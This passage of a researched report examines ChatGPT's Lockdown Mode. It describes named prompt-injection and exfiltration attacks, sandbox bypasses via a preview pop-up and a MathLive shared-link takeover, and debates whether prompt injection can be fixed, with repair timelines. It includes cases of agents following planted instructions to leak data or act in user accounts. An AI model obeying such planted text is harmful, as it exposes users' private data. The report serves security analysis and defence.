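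OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the other restrictions. Deep Research and Agent Mode are unavailable. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web, and it can't download files to analyse. Users can't allow code from Canvas to use the network.

These restrictions remove much of what OpenAI has added to ChatGPT since January 2025. Search results may be outdated or missing, so the setting is a poor choice for following the news. Users also lose shopping agents and Finances in ChatGPT, which depends on live connections. They can still upload files and generate images.

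OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise or the ChatGPT versions for education, healthcare and teachers. The company intended it for a small group of users at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users did not need it. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

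Someone with a personal account can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, for example to ask a question that needs live search. An attacker could try to exploit this option by planting text in a page that is later cached, so that ChatGPT tells Anna it can't answer properly until she turns the setting off. She would have to do that herself, and OpenAI reports no such attack. In a managed workspace, an administrator imposes the restrictions by assigning people a special role, and a workspace owner has to remove them from that role to restore access.

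### Different rules for apps

Lockdown Mode's limits on apps, formerly called connectors, depend on the type of account. On personal and self-serve Business accounts, it blocks apps from accessing outside services live or changing anything in them when that would conflict with its protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported in June that apps could still use synced data, which OpenAI had already copied from the outside service. ChatGPT can search that copy without sending a query to anyone else.

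Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app in a managed workspace. OpenAI leaves that choice to administrators because some important work depends on apps, and it ranks the risks for them.

OpenAI advises against letting accounts in Lockdown Mode even read from an untrusted app. It doesn't explain why, but a search sends a query to whoever runs the app, and ChatGPT could put private data in that query. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data this way, though it can give ChatGPT secrets that an attacker wants to steal by another route.

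Letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app is dangerous if a stranger might see what it writes. If an administrator lets ChatGPT post comments on GitHub, for example, a planted instruction could make it post a password on a public project, where the attacker could read it without running a server. Lockdown Mode would still prevent live browsing, but data could still leave through the comments. A company's protection therefore depends partly on how well its administrator understands each app.

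### What OpenAI says remains possible

Lockdown Mode does not stop ChatGPT from reading planted instructions. OpenAI warns that a cached web page or an uploaded file could still contain them and lead to a wrong answer. The setting also leaves memory, file uploads and conversation sharing unchanged.

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, which developers control separately. They can limit Codex to chosen websites and certain kinds of request. OpenAI marks this access "Elevated Risk", a label it introduced with Lockdown Mode for features whose risks current safeguards do not fully address.

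OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent every leak. It names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks.

Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it does not rely on an AI system that an attacker could also deceive. He said its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI's description supports this reading, since Lockdown Mode would add little if the defaults already blocked the same routes for taking data.

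### How the earlier attacks would have fared

Researchers demonstrated most of the earlier attacks before Lockdown Mode existed. The effects in the table are inferences from OpenAI's description of the setting, not test results.

| Attack | How it caused harm | Likely effect of Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer | The browser loaded an image from an address containing API keys | Blocks the leak if ChatGPT displays no web images |
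| ShadowLeak | Deep Research opened an address containing personal details | Blocks the leak |
| ZombieAgent, data theft | ChatGPT opened prepared addresses to spell out the data | Blocks the leak |
| ZombieAgent and Tainted Memories, stored instructions | False facts or an attacker's rules stayed in memory | Leaves the memory unchanged |
| ChatGPhish | A false alert directed the reader to an attacker's site | May remove the image, but not the text or link |
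| Check Point's DNS attack | A program put data into domain name lookups | Uncertain |
| Check Point's Artifactory attack | A program left data in a service that accounts shared | Uncertain, but may reduce the data available |
| Operator and Atlas attacks on logged-in sites | A browser agent acted in the user's accounts | Blocks them where it disables the agent |
| AgentForger | A forged agent emailed data to the attacker | Depends on the workspace's settings |

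Lockdown Mode seems strongest against attacks that used ChatGPT's browsing tools, because it turns off or replaces those tools. Its effect on the two container attacks is harder to predict, because OpenAI does not list running programs among the restrictions, and ChatGPT can still analyse uploaded files.

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode a week before it finished fixing the weakness that Check Point Research had exploited through domain name lookups. During that week, attackers may still have been able to use those lookups to secretly take data from accounts in Lockdown Mode. In the Artifactory attack, the data first moved within OpenAI's own network, so a ban on live requests to outside websites would not have stopped it. On a personal account, blocking live access to Gmail could have protected the mailbox, but the attacker might still have obtained the conversation and any uploaded files.

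An instruction in memory could also remain after the user turns Lockdown Mode off. Suppose Anna uploads a malicious file to a locked chat, and ChatGPT saves an instruction from it to memory. The instruction can't make the browsing tool send anything out while Lockdown Mode is on. If Anna later turns the mode off for another chat, ChatGPT might read the instruction with live tools available. This assumes that an uploaded file can still change memory in Lockdown Mode.

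AgentForger ran in a company workspace, where Lockdown Mode can leave apps enabled. OpenAI does not say on its help page whether Lockdown Mode stops Workspace Agents. The forged agent sent its findings by email, an action whose result the attacker could see. An administrator who followed OpenAI's advice would not have enabled sending email for an account in Lockdown Mode.

### The preview window that bypassed Lockdown Mode

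On 5 November 2026, researchers at Check Point disclosed that they had bypassed Lockdown Mode through a feature that lets ChatGPT write the code for a web page and show a working preview in the conversation. OpenAI runs the preview in a sandbox because the code might be malicious. The sandbox blocks the page from accessing ChatGPT's cookies and stored data, and prevents it from contacting outside servers without the user's consent.

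The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that the sandbox did not fully control pop-up windows, so a malicious preview could open one outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode did not restrict what it did.

Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* credits the discovery to Alexey Bukhteyev, who also found the Artifactory flaw. In the attack it describes, the victim talks to a custom GPT that the attacker built. The attacker could offer malware disguised as a ChatGPT update in a pop-up, though the victim still had to click the download link. If the victim was logged out, the attacker could also replace the main window with a fake login page.

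In ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, an attacker could steal messages without a click from the user because the app opened the window automatically. The user saw no sign of the leak. In a browser, the user first had to open the preview, according to the Russian article *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*.

The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* says the researchers gained access to the "entire chat history". Clubic describes only the theft of messages the victim sent to the malicious GPT, and does not report that the pop-up could open the victim's other conversations.

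OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September by removing two of the sandbox's permissions. It made the change on its servers, and Check Point confirmed that the technique no longer worked. OpenAI plans to close ChatGPT Classic on 30 January 2027.

### A separate flaw in shared conversations

A week before Check Point's disclosure, the security company Parameter Labs described another attack that used the HTML preview. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two attacks used different vulnerabilities in the same component. The dates given in Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) support this. Parameter Labs reported its attack on 18 October, and OpenAI reproduced it a month after repairing the flaw Check Point had found.

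The Parameter Labs attack began with a conversation the attacker published through ChatGPT's normal sharing feature. The conversation contained an HTML preview and an interactive mathematical graph. To display the graph, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a library with an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* explains that the library accepted messages containing web page code from any sender. The preview was isolated from the main ChatGPT page, but it could therefore pass code to that page through MathLive.

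The victim's browser then ran the attacker's code as part of ChatGPT's website. The same-origin policy did not block the code, because it had the same origin as the victim's chats. The code could list the victim's conversations, open ones the victim had never shared, send extracts to an outside server, and perform actions in the account.

In the first version, the victim had to click the preview. The researchers later made the preview open automatically, so the victim only had to open the shared link. *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* (menow.fr) points out that the danger came from a link the victim received, so people who had never shared a chat were also at risk. The link led to the real ChatGPT website, so checking the domain would not have helped.

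Parameter Labs tested the attack only between accounts it controlled and found no evidence that anyone had used it against real users. OpenAI raised the report's severity level on 21 October and blocked the attack in the web version of ChatGPT on 26 October. It paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison thought might be low for a flaw with such potential reach. On 31 October MathLive released a version that rejects messages from other origins unless a developer allows them.

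The published accounts include no test of this attack with Lockdown Mode on. None of the restrictions OpenAI lists would obviously stop it, since the code ran in the victim's browser and requested chats from ChatGPT's servers much as the website does.

### Why the model's restrictions did not cover the browser

Lockdown Mode mainly restricts the tools the model can use. ChatGPT's website and apps also run code on the user's device, and that code can contact other servers unless the browser or a sandbox prevents it. A web page displayed beside the model's answer may therefore be able to send data even when the model has no live browsing tool.

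The Parameter Labs attack would have worked even against a model that never followed planted instructions, because opening the shared conversation was enough to run the code. Check Point's attack was closer to prompt injection, since it could start with a malicious prompt or a custom GPT. But the messages left through the pop-up, and OpenAI closed that route without retraining the model.

Check Point and Parameter Labs both looked for weaknesses in how ChatGPT displayed web pages, so their attacks do not settle whether a persuasive email can make ChatGPT ignore Lockdown Mode. To show that it can, a researcher would have to make one of the restricted tools send data, for example by getting the cached browser to contact a live website. Neither group reported doing so.

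Check Point's result is evidence that data can leave a locked conversation. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and its warning about unforeseen combinations of features fits this case well. But users of ChatGPT Classic had turned on Lockdown Mode to prevent this kind of leak, and had given up live search and Deep Research for that protection.

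## Is prompt injection permanent but manageable, as OpenAI says?

OpenAI never promised that Lockdown Mode would stop every leak, and it says that prompt injection in general is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also says that finding and repairing attacks quickly can keep reducing the risk to users. Both claims can be true, just as banks have never ended card fraud but keep losses low enough for people to go on using cards. The first claim depends on how language models work, and the second on how well OpenAI's repairs have held up.

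### How OpenAI's position developed

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" on 22 October 2025, the day after Atlas launched. That wording left open the possibility of a solution. He said the goal was for people to be able to trust the agent with their browser as they would trust their most competent and security-aware colleague. The measures he listed included rapid response systems for blocking attack campaigns once OpenAI learned of them.

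Willison expected those systems to keep each new attack from working for long. But he doubted that safeguards could solve the problem, because a motivated attacker would find any remaining gap, however obscure. He also questioned the comparison between an AI system and a colleague. He would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, but nobody can hold an AI system accountable in that way.

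Two months later, OpenAI went further in its 22 December post on hardening Atlas, saying that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, would probably never be fully solved. It still expected its "rapid response loop" to "materially reduce real-world risk over time". In this loop, OpenAI uses attacks found by its automated attacker to improve its defences, and it said it could also use techniques it saw from real attackers. It hoped to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly, but did not explain how it measures real-world risk or how large a reduction it would consider material.

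OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn either claim since. In March 2026, it put more emphasis on limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. It also expected a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human worker, though it said such a model would not always be feasible or affordable. People often fall for scams, so a model could do better than a person and still be fooled. In June, Stuckey recommended Lockdown Mode for people at elevated risk but said it was "not meant for everyone" (quoted in Willison, 2026), so most users still rely on the ordinary defences.

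OpenAI's general explanation for users, *Understanding prompt injections*, was milder in late November 2026. It calls prompt injection an "evolving security challenge" and says OpenAI expects attackers to keep developing new methods. It neither repeats the sentence from December nor claims that OpenAI has a solution. The page still recommends logged-out mode in Atlas, more than three months after Atlas stopped working, so the milder wording may not reflect a change of mind.

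### Why the weakness may be permanent

In December, OpenAI said that the nature of prompt injection made deterministic guarantees "challenging", but it did not call them impossible. Such guarantees would hold whatever the attacker wrote.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the public and businesses on computer security, had published a fuller argument two weeks earlier. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the common comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. Databases keep commands and data apart, while a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to favour certain instructions, or marking some text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore considers it "very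 possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges for them. ChatGPT, for example, had access to Anna's mailbox, which the stranger who emailed her did not. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they cannot fully repair a language model, so they should reduce the chance of an attack and the harm it can do. He says a language model may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI largely agrees that the problem cannot be fully fixed, but it offers agents that work in people's email accounts.

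Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Tenable expected no systematic fix in the near future. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security as saying one could even call prompt injection "a feature, not a bug". An agent is useful partly because the text it reads affects what it does. Eriksen thought red teaming could catch obvious failures without changing this, and doubted that the benefits of AI browsers justified the risk for everyday users. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner also warned against using AI browsers, according to SC Media.

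### Why "permanent" may claim too much

The NCSC's argument shows that nothing in the design of current models rules out an attack, but it doesn't establish how often attacks must succeed. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the models' failure rate against indirect attacks fell from 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Future models may fail so rarely that attackers give up on most targets.

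It would still be hard to know when a model had reached that point, because OpenAI's models scored perfectly on known connector attacks while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

Better system design might prevent some harms without making the model harder to fool. David C credits Willison and Baibhav Bista with the rule that a model processing information from someone should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, ChatGPT could not search Anna's mailbox while reading the stranger's email, because the stranger has no right to search it. The email might still mislead the model, but the stranger could not get her passport number that way.

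The rule would also prevent useful work. Anna might want ChatGPT to read a supplier's invoice and find the matching order in her mailbox, but a supplier has no right to search her mailbox either. Developers could add exceptions for trusted senders or ask Anna to approve the search, but an attacker could try to exploit each exception. So it may be possible to prevent data theft in a particular product even if every language model remains open to manipulation, but the agent would be less capable.

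### Where the comparison with scams holds

Many of the attacks on ChatGPT resemble fraud against people. In its ShadowLeak email, Radware claimed authority it didn't have and warned that the report would be deficient if the agent left out a step. In its newsletter attack, Zenity presented harmful actions as ordinary parts of signing up. Both companies improved their stories until the agent accepted them, much as a fraudster revises a script after each failed call.

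The comparison also suggests useful defences, such as the refund limits in OpenAI's example of the customer service worker.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, whereas prompt injection exploits a flaw in the technology, which OpenAI is responsible for fixing. The article argues that equating the two shifts responsibility to users or suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. If the NCSC is right, the technical fix The Decoder wants may not exist. But The Decoder's point about responsibility still holds, because OpenAI decides which tools an agent has and what the agent can do without asking.

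### Where it fails: many copies of one model

An attacker can practise a prompt injection on their own ChatGPT account and then use the successful text against many other users, because users often share the same model and standing instructions. A fraudster usually cannot rehearse on the intended victim, and people differ from each other more than these accounts do.

Suppose an attacker writes 100 scam emails, each of which would fool 1 per cent of its recipients. Sending any one of them to 1,000 people would produce about 10 victims. Now suppose the targets are copies of one model, and 99 of the emails fool no copy while the last fools every copy. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but the attacker can test all 100 emails in advance and send only the one that works to 1,000 users of that model, who could all become victims.

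Real attacks fall between these extremes because a model's output varies from run to run, and users have different files and make different requests. In OpenAI's test, the ShadowLeak email worked half the time when the user made a suitable request. That is much closer to the second example than the first, at least for people who make such a request.

An attacker may not have to contact each victim. Tenable set up websites on obscure topics and got them into the search results that ChatGPT uses. When the researchers asked ChatGPT an innocent question about one of these topics, it read their site and followed the instructions planted there. One such site could affect anyone who asked about its topic, although a site on a popular topic would have to compete with many others to appear in the results.

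Identical copies also help the defender, because OpenAI can give every user an updated model or block an address for all of them at once, whereas a bank can't teach all its customers to recognise a new scam overnight. OpenAI may also be able to detect attackers while they are still developing an attack. David C recommends that developers log failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually have to refine their methods. Radware's early versions of ShadowLeak produced many such failures. OpenAI could notice one account repeatedly trying to send data to an unfamiliar address before any victim received the malicious email.

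The harm a new attack does therefore depends heavily on how long it works before OpenAI detects and blocks it. A slow fix matters more here than it would for a scam that fools one person in a hundred.

In October 2025, Stuckey instead compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s. He thought people would need to learn responsible habits, as they had with viruses. Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses. He thought efforts to stop them had gone much better on phones, whose operating systems tightly restrict what software can do.

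### Fixed barriers and layered defences

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, argued for such restrictions at Black Hat in August 2026. He prefers to call prompt injection "persuasion", because his team's attacks convinced agents that a harmful action was the right one. According to SC Media, he said soft guardrails, which are instructions to a model about what not to do, are mostly useless because a smart model will find a way around them. He wants hard boundaries written into the software.

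His team's work on Atlas partly supports his view. The defences that depended on judgment failed, while the apparent block on purchases worked until the researchers bypassed it using Amazon's shopping assistant.

OpenAI argues for several overlapping defences, so that one can stop an attack that another misses. If a model followed 1 attack in 100 and a monitor missed 1 in 20, only 1 in 2,000 would get past both, assuming their failures were unrelated. But attackers search for text that the model will follow and that also looks harmless to the monitor, which would make the failures related. Willison worried that such layers create a false sense of security, because an attack that is harder but still possible will eventually succeed.

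OpenAI and Bargury disagree less than his remarks suggest. OpenAI's link check already works without relying on the model's judgment, and David C likewise tells designers to focus on safeguards outside the model. The dispute is mainly about how much an agent should be allowed to do when only the judgment of the model or a tired user can stop a stranger's text from triggering a serious action.

Fixed barriers can't stop every attack, though. In OpenAI's own demonstration, an email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Employees are allowed to write to their chief executive, so software that only checked the recipient would have let the letter through. Catching it requires judging whether the user wanted to resign. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the updated agent detects this email and asks the user what to do.

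### How long repairs have taken

The table lists the main findings with their publicly known dates. Blank cells mean no reliable date has been found. The last column gives a later attack with a similar flaw or result, whether or not OpenAI had fixed the earlier one by then.

| Finding | Reported to OpenAI | Repaired | Made public | Days from report to repair | Related attack that later worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
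| Bypass of the url_safe link check | 10 Dec 2024 | | | | AgentFlayer, Aug 2025 |
| Memory injection through web search | 23 Dec 2024 | | | | ZombieAgent, Sep 2025 |
| Operator leak from logged-in sites | | | Feb 2025 | About 14 | BioShocking, Oct 2025 |
| Link that submitted a request to ChatGPT | 15 Apr 2025 | 11 Jul 2025 | | 87 | AgentForger, Jun 2026 |
| ShadowLeak | 18 Jun 2025 | Early Aug 2025 | 18 Sep 2025 | About 50 | ZombieAgent, Sep 2025 |
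| AgentFlayer | | | Aug 2025 | | Image version of ZombieAgent, Sep 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | 26 Sep 2025 | 16 Dec 2025 | 8 Jan 2026 | 81 | None found |
| Atlas address bar | | | 24 Oct 2025 | | None found |
| Tainted Memories | | | Oct 2025 | | None found |
| BioShocking | 30 Oct 2025 | | Jun 2026 | | WhatsApp attack on Atlas, Jan 2026 |
| WhatsApp and Amazon attacks on Atlas | 11 Jan 2026 | | 5 Aug 2026 | | None found |
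| Domain name lookups from the container | | 20 Feb 2026 | 30 Mar 2026 | | Shared package service, Jun 2026 |
| ChatGPhish | | | 29 May 2026 | | None found |
| AgentForger | 4 Jun 2026 | 8 Jun 2026 | 23 Jul 2026 | 4 | None found |
| Shared package service | | | 8 Sep 2026 | | None found |
| Pop-up that bypassed Lockdown Mode | | 18 Sep 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 | | Shared-conversation takeover, Oct 2026 |
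| Shared-conversation takeover | 18 Oct 2026 | 26 Oct 2026 | Late Oct 2026 | 8 | None found |

Most of the exact dates come from the finders' timelines. The date for the memory injection is the day Tenable first asked OpenAI for a security contact. For the pop-up, InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) gives 18 September as the day OpenAI told Check Point about the repair, so the repair may have come slightly earlier. OpenAI gives no exact date for its disputed update against the WhatsApp and Amazon attacks.

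The time between report and repair is known for only six of the 17 findings, and two of those intervals are approximate. The six intervals range from 4 to 87 days. The shortest two are from 2026 and the longest two from 2025, which fits OpenAI's claim that it is getting faster. But six intervals are too few to show a trend, and the findings differed in severity and in how much work they took to fix. For example, the shared-conversation takeover was an ordinary web flaw that let a stranger read private chats, so OpenAI had good reason to fix it quickly.

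AgentForger is most fairly compared with the earlier flaw that let a link submit a request to ChatGPT, because in both cases ChatGPT treated text in a link as the user's own. OpenAI took 87 days to fix the earlier flaw. Tenable records that the first fix failed and that OpenAI then asked the researchers for ideas. OpenAI fixed AgentForger in 4 days, but this similar flaw had appeared in a new product about nine months after OpenAI finished repairing the old one.

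Attackers may also be able to exploit a flaw long before anyone reports it. If the Workspace Agents builder had the flaw from its launch on 22 April 2026, attackers could have exploited it for up to 47 days, even though OpenAI took only four days to respond to the report.

Some of the delays arose before anyone wrote a fix. Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent within four days, but the fix came 77 days later. Radware says OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without telling the researchers and did not acknowledge the flaw until September. Tenable asked for updates on the url_safe bypass six times between December 2024 and March 2025, and published its advisory while the bypass still worked. These cases predate OpenAI's December post, and the newer record is better. But a company that relies on rapid response also needs to handle outside reports quickly.

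### Closing a route and removing the weakness

Nine of the 17 findings were followed by a related attack that worked. The count depends on which attacks one considers related, and there has been less time for new attacks to follow the recent findings. It does not mean that nine repairs failed, because in several cases OpenAI had not yet fixed the earlier flaw, or the later attack achieved a similar result in a different way.

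OpenAI can train the model to resist a particular email attack, close one route through which data leaks, or block many variations of a route at once, as the index of known addresses does. None of these fixes prevents the model from treating a stranger's text as an instruction.

Each repair made it harder to steal data through web addresses, as OpenAI had hoped, even though the model could still be misled. ZombieAgent leaked data more slowly than ShadowLeak, and the later index rule should allow only an even slower leak.

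Other results show that fixing one route for leaking data can leave similar ones open. Besides the ZombieAgent attack through OpenAI's servers, Radware made a version that leaked data through images in the user's browser. It worked in September 2025, after OpenAI had patched AgentFlayer, though Radware found it less reliable and easier to block. Check Point later took data out of ChatGPT's container through domain name lookups and then through the shared package service, where a rule about web pages did not apply.

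Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o, then confirmed in 2025 that several of its demonstrations still worked with the newer GPT-5. No outside researchers have published a comparison of the same attacks on GPT-5.6 and Astra in ChatGPT.

### What the record leaves out

The findings demonstrate what an attacker could do to a prepared account, not how often anyone tries. If ten researchers each found one flaw in a year, the next year's total might double only because twenty were looking. The number of findings is therefore weak evidence of whether ChatGPT became safer.

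Researchers also seldom publish attempts that failed. Radware and Zenity described some that preceded a successful attack, but a team that spent a month on ChatGPT and found nothing would have little to announce. Such results would be useful evidence for OpenAI's claim, and their absence makes its defences look weaker than they may be. Some researchers or criminals may also have found successful attacks that they haven't disclosed.

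Many of the finders, including Radware and Zenity, sell protection against the attacks they publicise, so they have a reason to choose dramatic examples. But OpenAI fixed several of the reported flaws and published its own test of the ShadowLeak email, which is evidence that the attacks were not fake. OpenAI sells the agents, so it has a reason to play the attacks down. It has not published a list of reported flaws with repair dates, so outsiders depend on the finders for most of the chronology.

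### Evidence of real attacks

No confirmed malicious use of prompt injection against ChatGPT's agents, connectors or Atlas was known by late November 2026. Radware said it had not seen ShadowLeak used, and reports on AgentForger, the domain name attack and the shared-conversation takeover found no evidence of abuse. InfoCom notes that Check Point's work on Lockdown Mode documents no mass theft of real conversations.

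One apparent exception appears in a database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before OpenAI's repair. This probably misreports Radware's tests as real thefts, since the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated and Radware's own account describes only demonstrations.

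OpenAI writes about real attacks only in general terms. In December 2025 it said it looked for active attacks across its services, and in March 2026 it described "real-world versions" that increasingly resembled social engineering. Its example was the ShadowLeak email, which researchers had written. OpenAI named no victim and did not say how many attacks it had seen or how many had succeeded.

The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because a person whose data leaked through ShadowLeak or the domain name lookups might never find out, or might blame something else if a criminal used the data.

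Criminals may also have had easier options so far, such as ordinary phishing. David C points out that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. He warns that a similar wave of breaches could follow as companies build language models into most of their software. If that happens, past repair times may be a poor guide to future ones, because OpenAI would face many attackers at once, few of whom would report what they found.

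OpenAI is in the best position to measure the risk, because it can search its own records for the addresses, links and lookups that researchers used. It could publish how many accounts each attack reached before the fix, without naming anyone or revealing how the attack worked. It has not done so for any of the 17 findings in the table.
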